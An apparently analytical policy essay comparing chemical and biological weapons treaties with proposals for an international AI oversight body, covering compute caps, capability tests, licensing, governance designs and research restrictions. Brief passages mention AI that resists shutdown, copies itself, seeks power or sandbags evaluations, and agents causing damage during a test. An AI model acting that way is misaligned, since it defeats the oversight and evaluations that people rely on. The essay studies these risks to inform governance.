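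Syria joined in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, and under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. But President Bashar al-Assad's government had kept part of its programme secret, and its forces went on using chemical weapons. Inspectors noticed gaps in the declaration and kept reporting that it was inaccurate and incomplete. In 2018 members also gave the OPCW authority to name those responsible for attacks. By January 2026 its investigators had identified the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

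The consequences for Syria were mild. Members suspended its voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done so to any country (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Heavier measures were up to the Security Council, where, as Wasil and colleagues note, Russia used its veto to protect Assad.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. By November 2025 they had visited 19 sites, including 15 that the old government had never declared, and had concluded that it deliberately left important parts of the programme out of its declaration. Syria had originally declared 26 locations, and the OPCW believes there may be about 100 more.

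In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of hidden bombs and rockets in Syria. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that Syria corrected its declaration in June, adding a production plant, two storage sites and munitions. It regained its vote in July and destroyed 42 empty aerial bombs under supervision in August. Defence24 counts 19 unresolved questions about the original declaration.

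Inspectors had known for years that Syria's declaration was false, but they could find the weapons only after the government changed. Deutsch reports that the OPCW might now have to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria for lack of money, and Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, adds that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

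### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC is much shorter than the CWC and creates no organisation. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. This is an earlier version of the general-purpose criterion, and it has remained useful because it covers pathogens that nobody could have engineered in 1972. Members must also destroy any stocks or turn them to peaceful use, not pass them on, and enforce the ban at home. The articles do not expressly ban the use of biological weapons, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already forbidden their use in war.

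The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors because the Soviet Union would not accept them on its territory. The United States did not insist, since it had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and saw little military value in them. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

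Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been expected to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants, biodefence programmes and unusual disease outbreaks. Nobody checks the reports, and in recent years only around half of the members have sent one. The treaty's permanent staff is an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which has three full-time people for 187 member states, according to Wasil and colleagues. The 2022 review conference approved a fourth post.

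The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that look after the treaty's official documents, broke the treaty almost from the start. From 1973 it ran a secret programme through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Wasil and colleagues report that the programme employed over 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Some former Soviet biologists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, a suspicion that inspections might have eased.

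Western governments had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it. The scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and another, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992.

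### The failed protocol and the talks in 2026

After the Cold War, members tried to add the missing inspections. A group of experts known as VEREX studied possible methods, and from 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have created an organisation to handle declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text, and the negotiations collapsed.

Wasil and colleagues give two reasons why the United States rejected the protocol. The first was that it was too weak. The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that a cheating country could still hide a large weapons program at sites the rules did not require it to declare. The second was that visits would expose the secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. Stricter inspections would have addressed the first objection but made the second worse. Mahley was right that hidden sites were the main problem,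 as Iraq had already shown, but rejecting the protocol left inspectors without access even to declared sites.

Members did not return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on seven topics, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains. They had hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. By the end of August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the support unit counted 93.5% of the draft as green, which marks agreed text, or yellow. Only five working days of negotiation remained, in December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could collapse without an agreement.

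Even success in December would leave the BWC without inspectors. The draft would create two bodies, one to help members with peaceful biology and one to review new science. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) describes a proposal to model the second on the CWC's Scientific Advisory Board. On verification, delegates were still negotiating which subjects future discussions might cover. Some were privately wondering whether they would make more progress under the Geneva Protocol. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that any new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture, which would add to an agenda that members have not finished.

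### What the contrast proves

Wasil and colleagues compared the two conventions with the IAEA, the START treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on export controls. For each, they looked at its purpose, powers and governance, and at a case of suspected cheating. They conclude that verification is essential, that inspections were crucial to the IAEA, the OPCW and START, and that the lack of inspections undermined the BWC. They also find that requiring consensus can lead to gridlock, and that inspectorates depend on others to punish violations. In their view, how much inspection governments will tolerate depends on how dangerous they think the technology is.

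These conclusions are plausible, but five cases are too few to separate the effect of inspectors from the effects of other differences between the cases. The CWC's largest achievement, the destruction of the declared stockpiles, happened in large part because governments no longer wanted the weapons. In 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of what they had. Inspectors gave each side proof that the other was destroying its weapons, but inspections were not the original reason for destroying them.

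Diplomats wrote the BWC when the Soviet Union rejected foreign inspectors on principle, and finished the CWC after Moscow had dropped that objection. Good relations between the main powers may therefore explain both the CWC's inspectors and some of its success.

Pathogens are also harder to inspect than chemicals. An army needs tonnes of a nerve agent to fight a war, and making that much requires a sizeable plant, storage and deliveries of ingredients. Bacteria, however, can be grown from a tiny sample. With enough food and space, a single cell that divides every 30 minutes would have 2⁴⁸ descendants, about 280 trillion, after a day. An inspector who found nothing missing from a freezer would therefore learn very little, because a thief needs only a trace and can grow the rest. The same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, and a cheat can destroy a culture before the inspectors arrive.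 Some dangerous germs, including anthrax, also occur naturally in soil, so finding them doesn't prove that anyone was making a weapon.

The Soviet case gives a rough idea of how much inspectors could have done. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites by agreement. They left convinced that the work there was meant for weapons, but their hosts denied it, and the programme continued after the visit. The visitors learned more than the treaty's paperwork had revealed in 16 years, though Pasechnik had told them what to look for.

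In Syria, inspectors did not prevent or end the cheating, but they produced an official record of it while it was happening, and members used that record to suspend Syria and identify perpetrators. No equivalent body could investigate the Soviet Union, so governments that suspected it of cheating had only their own intelligence, which others could disbelieve. Inspectors are worth having for such a record alone, but an AI treaty would also need a way to act on what they report.

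### Which features suit AI

The general-purpose criterion would suit a ban on misuse. A treaty could forbid anyone to develop or use an AI system to make biological weapons, whatever the system's design, and the rule would cover future models. The criterion fits loss of control less well. A company might build a superintelligence to cure disease and then lose control of it. The criterion would permit the project because its purpose is peaceful, even though the system's capabilities make it dangerous. A ban on superintelligence therefore also needs limits on things inspectors can measure, much as the CWC adds its schedules to the general rule.

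Those limits would have to change faster than the schedules do. More than two years passed between the Novichok attack in England and June 2020, when the additions took effect. The earlier MIRI treaty would let the head of the technical secretariat change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This gives one official a lot of power, but a threshold would be badly out of date after a two-year wait.

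The CWC's inspection of private industry is probably its most useful precedent for AI. China and the United States both already let international inspectors into privately owned chemical plants, so neither can easily argue that such visits are unacceptable in principle. There are also far fewer of the largest AI data centres than the 5,000 or so chemical plants. AI inspectors would likely want an equivalent of the instruments that recognise only treaty-relevant chemicals, such as a tool that confirms whether a training run broke the limit without revealing the company's code or data. The tool would have to be very secure, because leaked weights could give a thief the finished model, while a leaked chemical recipe loses a company some business.

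The frequency of CWC inspections would not carry over, since even monthly visits could miss an entire training run.

Training a frontier model still resembles large-scale chemical production, but the finished model is more like a pathogen because it can be copied. Knowledge also spreads when researchers publish better training methods or take them to new employers, and each improvement lets a smaller facility do what once needed a large one.

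If that continues, an AI treaty could start with the CWC's advantages and gradually take on the BWC's difficulties. This is a reason to agree on inspections while dangerous training still needs sites that are hard to hide. Mahley's objection would also be likely to return, because inspectors of declared data centres would miss a small undeclared one. Tracking chips from the factory and allowing inspections of suspected sites could answer his objection only in part, and governments would have to decide whether partial coverage was better than none.

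## Giving the body legal powers

An AI oversight body would get its legal powers from its founding treaty, the agreement between states that creates the body. The table lists what the treaty would have to settle and how a private foundation would manage without a treaty.

| Clause | What a treaty could provide | What a private foundation would have |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Capacity to own property, sign contracts and make agreements with governments under international law | Capacity to own property and sign contracts under one country's law |
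| Immunities and host state | Protection of staff, files and premises from arrest, lawsuits and searches; visas for staff and delegates | None; a court could order it to hand over a company's secrets |
| Right of entry | A duty on every member to admit inspectors | Access only where an owner agrees |
| Technical thresholds | A procedure for changing limits that bind members | Freedom to revise its own advice, which binds nobody |
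| Voting | Rules on which governments decide, and by what majority | A board of trustees with no authority over governments |
| Funding | Dues that members legally owe | Donations, perhaps from the companies it inspects |
| Staffing | Officials whom governments may not instruct | Employees who must obey the law wherever they work |
| Reporting | A duty to tell members about violations | Confidentiality clauses and the risk of a libel suit |

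Governments can give a private organisation some of these powers. The International Committee of the Red Cross is an association under Swiss law, yet the Geneva Conventions entitle its delegates to visit prisoners of war, and many governments have granted it immunities. An AI foundation could develop in the same way, but it would still need a treaty to give it a right of entry.

### Drafting the clauses

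The oversight body would need legal personality to sign an agreement with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it cannot join most treaties. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. The oversight body could sign one only if its founding treaty let it make agreements in its own name.

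The host state needs to be chosen carefully because it controls who can enter. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa to address the UN in New York, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggest Singapore as a possible site for an international laboratory, partly because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

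Technical limits need a faster procedure than ordinary treaty amendments, which can take years to ratify. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years to keep the permitted level of capability the same. The Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster procedure. Its members can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it.

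Relying on governments' dues is a weak point, as the American arrears at the OPCW show. A treaty could instead charge large buyers of AI chips. The international funds that compensate victims of oil tanker spills collect money in a similar way, from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. Governments could still obstruct the charge, but inspectors' salaries would no longer depend on yearly votes in national parliaments.

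The reporting clause should leave little to discretion. The IAEA's statute requires its inspectors to report non-compliance. The MIRI draft also requires any member government that discovers a training run above the limit to halt it and tell the technical body.

### Three designs

The MIRI draft concentrates authority in an Executive Council. Its members would be the United States and China, and it could add others later. The council would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the director-general and approve challenge inspections, all by consensus. Either country could also veto a decision of the Coalition Technical Body.

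The director-general would keep the earlier MIRI treaty's 30-day emergency power over compute limits. This power would also cover the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. Either country could end an emergency change by refusing to extend it. The article that creates these organs leaves out legal personality, immunities and the host state, so negotiators would have to add provisions on all three.

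The United States and China, the two leading members, would have a good deal of power over the others. A training run above 10²² FLOP anywhere in the coalition would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen H100s could do that much computing in about a week at their rated speed, so the two governments would be ruling on fairly modest projects in other countries.

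Proposals for a UN institution are vaguer. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged states in September to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when AI crosses capability thresholds. Enabling verification could mean employing inspectors or only publishing guidance for inspectors who work for others.

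An oversight body's powers depend more on how it is legally created than on whether it belongs to the UN. The General Assembly can create a body by a vote, but it cannot oblige a country to admit inspectors. The Security Council can, as it did with Iraq in 1991, but any permanent member could veto such an order. A UN inspectorate for AI would therefore need its own treaty, as the IAEA and the OPCW have. Both work with the UN but answer to their own members.

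A multinational project would go further and build advanced AI itself. Hausenloy and colleagues describe one called MAGIC, which would be the only laboratory in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. It would work in a guarded facility cut off from the internet, starting with models no more capable than existing ones and moving to more capable models only if it could show that the earlier ones were safe. Members would ban such training elsewhere and check one another's enforcement. All members would share benefits such as medical discoveries, but only vetted scientists would do the most advanced research.

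A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), claims that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of powerful AI. The MAGIC paper contains no voting rules to support that claim, and it leaves aside how governments would enforce the ban and whether they would agree to it.

Forethought proposes voting rules in what it calls work in progress. The project it describes would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be based on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models. Outside investors could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no vote.

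Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or setting its goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States alone could block any of these steps, as could any four other founders.

| Question | MIRI draft | UN institution on the OPCW's pattern | Multinational project |
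|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The United States and China, by consensus | A conference of all members and an elected council | Forethought: governments, in proportion to investment |
| Who changes the limits? | The director-general for 30 days, then the council | Members, by the majority the treaty sets | MAGIC: the consortium lowers its compute limit over time |
| Who checks? | The technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Its own inspectors | MAGIC: members check one another |
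| Who pays? | Council members | All members, through dues | Forethought: investors |
| Who does the work? | Staff under a director-general whom the council appoints | Staff under a director-general whom members appoint | Forethought: AI companies under contract; MAGIC: its own scientists |

### A small council or every country

Guterres argued for universal membership at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The argument is practical as well as moral, because a government that had no say in the rules has less reason to enforce them. Hausenloy and colleagues add that a ban on outside development works better the more countries take part.

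The MIRI team prefers a small council because fewer governments would have to agree before the rules could change. Other parties could join some discussions by invitation but would have no vote. Forethought also favours a small group of founders, and admits that its list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It thinks a UN-led project would be less feasible and more prone to stalemate, but concedes that its own plan is more likely to leave out China, which could lead to a race or a war.

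Small councils can deadlock too. Read literally, the MIRI draft's consensus rule would let either the United States or China veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. The draft relies partly on each country's intelligence services to make up for this. Under the CWC's rule, an inspection goes ahead if the council fails to agree, so the CWC's 41-member council might act faster than a council of two.

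As a compromise, a small council could take urgent technical decisions, which a large majority of all members could reverse, and inspections could go ahead by default. However, the United States and China might refuse to join without their vetoes.

### Safeguards against abuse

People would have a reason to seek control of a body that can stop everyone else from building advanced AI. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse central control of AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument supports having an agreement, but the agreement would still need careful safeguards.

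The MIRI draft includes some protections, requiring the technical body to log access to sensitive data and barring inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training site. But the director-general could exempt activities deemed safe, even from the main compute limit, unless the United States or China objected. If those two governments reached an understanding, they could exempt their own projects and hold everyone else to the rules. A duty to publish each exemption, with reasons, would make this harder.

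Forethought worries most that the United States would seize the project once it had succeeded. Half the data centres would be in the United States, so the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches to shut them down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and split them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. Splitting the weights would protect stored copies better than a model already running in an American data centre. Any founder with a grievance could use a kill switch as a bargaining tool.

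Any project that builds AI while its members ban rivals has a conflict of interest. The members of Forethought's project would own shares in the only legal developer, so they would profit from a finding that an outside laboratory had broken the rules. Inspectors with no stake in the project would be more credible.

Inspectors also need protection from the body's member states. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The MIRI draft allows a director-general two four-year terms, but appointments need consensus, so either the United States or China could block the second. A longer, non-renewable term would give the director-general less reason to please either country.

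Immunity could also stop those harmed by the body from suing it. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and about 10,000 people died. Victims sued in New York, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld the UN's immunity. A company whose model leaked through an inspector could be similarly unable to sue, so the treaty would need an independent tribunal to hear such claims.

An expiry date can keep early bargains from becoming permanent. Forethought would replace its proposed treaty within five years of the creation of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat, the model for the proposal, gives some grounds for optimism. Its American member started with 61% of the votes in 1964, but the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped every member at 40%.

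### What already exists

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI. The Panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and assess existing research without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The Panel's September brief covered AI safety and loss of human control. WAM reports that Guterres encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to contribute their expertise. The Panel cannot require them to do so, and it depends on what companies and governments choose to share.

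The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue can give countries outside the leading AI powers a chance to state their views, but it cannot adopt binding rules.

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a treaty, which representatives of 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. By August it had 38 founding members, but no G7 or European Union country had joined, and neither had India.

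Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist, sets out the terms of the WAICO treaty in Kommersant. Each member has one vote on a council that seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. The secretariat is in Shanghai. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. WAICO may take donations from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves, but the treaty doesn't limit one donor's share or require a public register of gifts.

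WAICO covers only civilian AI, so a military laboratory would be outside its remit. It coordinates standards, trains specialists and runs joint projects, but does not carry out inspections. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI even without formal authority. This is plausible, since China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for 30 of them.

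China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported later that month that Russia's government had accepted it. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing, but China's foreign ministry in November still spoke of setting up the organisation. Its members could widen its mandate later, but the United States is unlikely to admit inspectors from a Shanghai-based organisation it has not joined.

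## Writing the central rule: what is banned, capped or licensed

An oversight body can enforce only the rule its members have agreed to. Drafters have proposed four kinds of rule: a ban on superintelligence, a cap on the computing power used to train a model, limits that apply once a model shows dangerous abilities in tests, and licences for developers who meet safety conditions. Several proposals combine them, since each kind misses cases that another would cover.

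### A ban on superintelligence itself

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. The institute reports more than 70,000 signatures.

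A ban of this kind covers every route to superintelligence, including methods nobody has invented yet. Like the general-purpose criterion, it is weakest against accidents, because a company that only wants to sell a better assistant can honestly deny that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues compare it to the international ban on blinding lasers, which forbids armies to use lasers designed to blind people but does not stop anyone from making one by accident. Their draft therefore also forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent.

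The legal definition of superintelligence could determine whether companies may keep selling their current AI products. Sanders and Casar (2026), in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise their US bill as covering AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first criterion might cover chatbots already on sale. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a narrower test, under which the AI must surpass humans in most fields.

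If a ban defined by purpose failed, governments would probably find out late. They would argue over whether each new model fell under the ban, and the first undisputed evidence of failure might be a system that nobody could switch off.

### A cap on training compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as information security and outside audits. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits.

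A developer can work out a run's compute before it starts, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Arms control has used numerical caps before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which avoided arguments over what counted as a large bomb.

Compute is only a stand-in for danger. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the main proposals, including a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, a licensing plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, and a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI. They found wide support for compute thresholds as a first filter, but they also report the objection that the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern that could change.

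| Training compute | Proposals and laws that use this threshold |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Miotti: safety rules begin |
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft: monitoring and prior approval begin |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI draft: ban on further training of existing models. Bilge: only a joint international laboratory may go higher |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft and Miotti: ban on new models. Trager and colleagues: regulation begins |
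| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act: models presumed to pose systemic risk. PauseAI: regulation begins. Sanders and Casar: temporary pause |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked: developers must report to the government |

Treaty drafters mostly choose lower thresholds than legislators. The EU and Biden thresholds were meant to pick out the largest models for extra scrutiny, while the lower treaty thresholds are meant to stop or control development well before it becomes dangerous.

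The unit of measurement also needs a careful definition. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most training with shorter 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that its training run used almost no FLOP as the treaty defines them. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

A cap on training compute covers large training runs whatever their purpose, but it misses models that become more capable in other ways, such as by computing for longer before they answer. It also becomes less effective as training methods improve. A warning sign of this would be a model trained below the cap that scored as well as older models trained above it. Testing models below the cap could reveal this well before a disaster.

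### Limits triggered by tests

In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that they wanted the lines in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They did not say what the lines should be. An earlier statement, signed by many of the same people, proposed banning AI that copies itself without human help, seeks power, carries out cyber-attacks on its own or deliberately does badly on tests (sandbagging). A year after the call, the 22 leaders behind Finland's declaration were still asking UN members to explore an institution, so governments were a long way from enforcing red lines.

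The Sanders and Casar bill has a longer list of bans. According to Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, it would ban systems that can resist shutdown, improve themselves without human help, greatly speed up AI research, or make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons easier to build.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which whether a model needs testing depends on its compute, and whether it may continue depends on the test results. Government AI safety institutes would examine each of these models during training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the member state would have to pause the project.

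The advantage of capability limits is that they target what people fear. They would block a dangerous model but allow a large, harmless one. However, the tests for dangerous capabilities are poor. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list every way an AI might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

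Test results are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. Sandbagging makes failing a test weaker evidence of safety, because a model that hid its ability would also fail.

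Testing also comes late, because developers have to at least partly train a model before anyone can test it, and a thief could copy it in the meantime. In the Hugging Face hack, the AI agents did their damage during the evaluation. Governments would know that capability limits were failing if a model that had passed its tests caused a serious incident, or if two institutes reached opposite verdicts on the same model.

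### Licences with safety conditions

Righetti expects that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous before they can stop it. A licence reverses this burden, because the developer must satisfy the regulator first. In the plan by Trager and colleagues, firms would need a licence to train above a set amount of compute, and companies that rent out computing power could turn away firms without one. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would require government authorisation to develop an advanced model and approval to deploy it.

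Scholefield and colleagues' treaty comes close to licensing. It would require audits of a developer's security and management and let safety institutes demand a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is below a stated level. US nuclear regulators, for example, require a reactor's chance of serious core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate this partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for loss of control over an AI, so a safety case for a very advanced model would rest largely on judgement.

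Licensing can catch a company whose models pass their tests but whose security is weak. It misses developers who never apply and dangers the regulator does not understand. Repeated incidents at licensed firms, or a regulator that never refused anyone, would suggest that licensing is not working. The US government currently opposes the idea, and The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

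### The MIRI draft's numbers

The MIRI draft uses all four kinds of rule. It bans ASI and caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval, which works like a licence. The developer must first hand over its code and data for review, and may use only training techniques on an approved list. The technical body can also test models and adjust the limits based on the results.

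The draft would separately ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is further training that adapts a finished model or adds to its skills. The draft would also require any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be at a declared and supervised site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

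The hardware limit exists to make illegal training slow. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each H100 achieves 40% of its rated 10¹⁵ operations a second:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

Dividing each limit by this speed gives the time an unsupervised cluster of the largest legal size would need to reach that limit. Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed.

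| Limit | What happens above it | Time at 40% use | Time on the MIRI assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring and approval | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on any training | 5 years | 2 years |

A small hidden cluster could therefore exceed the monitoring limit within weeks but would take years to reach the main ban. Someone with 16 chips and a downloaded model could exceed the post-training limit in only a few months, so negotiators might want a lower hardware limit. Scher and colleagues mention eight chips as a possibility, though they expect even clusters of 16 to be hard to detect.

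### How better algorithms weaken the cap

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it will fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in five years. A legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. That is 24 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which MIRI says only about 30 models had passed by 2025.

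Some newer estimates put the rate higher. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that it was about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 10²⁴ run five years from now would match a run of about 10²⁷ today. In December 2025 Aaron Scher, one of the draft's authors, argued from a rough analysis that the compute needed to match an existing model might be falling by a factor of up to 60 a year.

| Yearly improvement | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ run after one year | After two years | After five years |
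|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 60 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 7.8 × 10³² |

The last figure is too extreme to be a credible forecast, since a million H100s at 40% utilization would need about 60,000 years for a run of that size. But at the fastest rate, the cap would be badly out of date within a year, and Miotti's annual meeting would come too late. Scholefield and colleagues cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's suggestion that regulators might revise thresholds every couple of months.

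Lowering the cap works only for a while. To hold capability constant at the threefold rate, the cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years, which 16 H100s could reach in about a week. The limit on unsupervised hardware would have to shrink in proportion, from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the rule would start to cover home computers between three and a half and five years from now. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

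### Why the draft restricts research

The MIRI draft restricts research mainly to stop this erosion of the cap. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could come with little warning. An entirely new approach to AI might need too little compute for any cap to restrict it.

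The restrictions cover research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and advances in the design or manufacture of AI chips. A division of the technical body would class each topic as either controlled, meaning work could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Governments would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing prohibited research, and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal.

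One objection to the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues is that it gives up useful AI capabilities, as they admit. Some of the losses would fall outside AI laboratories. For example, more efficient chips would reduce the electricity that data centres use, but the draft restricts research on them because they would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

Others will object on grounds of scientific freedom, but governments have restricted research before. A US law of 1946 treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption as a weapon and restricted its export,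 yet strong encryption spread abroad anyway. AI research would be harder to contain than bomb design, because thousands of people outside government already know the field.

The boundaries are vague as well. The draft restricts work that would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities towards superintelligence, and permits work on specific applications if it does not advance general abilities. Researchers often cannot tell in advance which kind of work they are doing. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on translation, and an official reviewing their proposal in 2017 could reasonably have classed it as work on a specific application. Avoiding such mistakes would mean forbidding a lot of harmless work.

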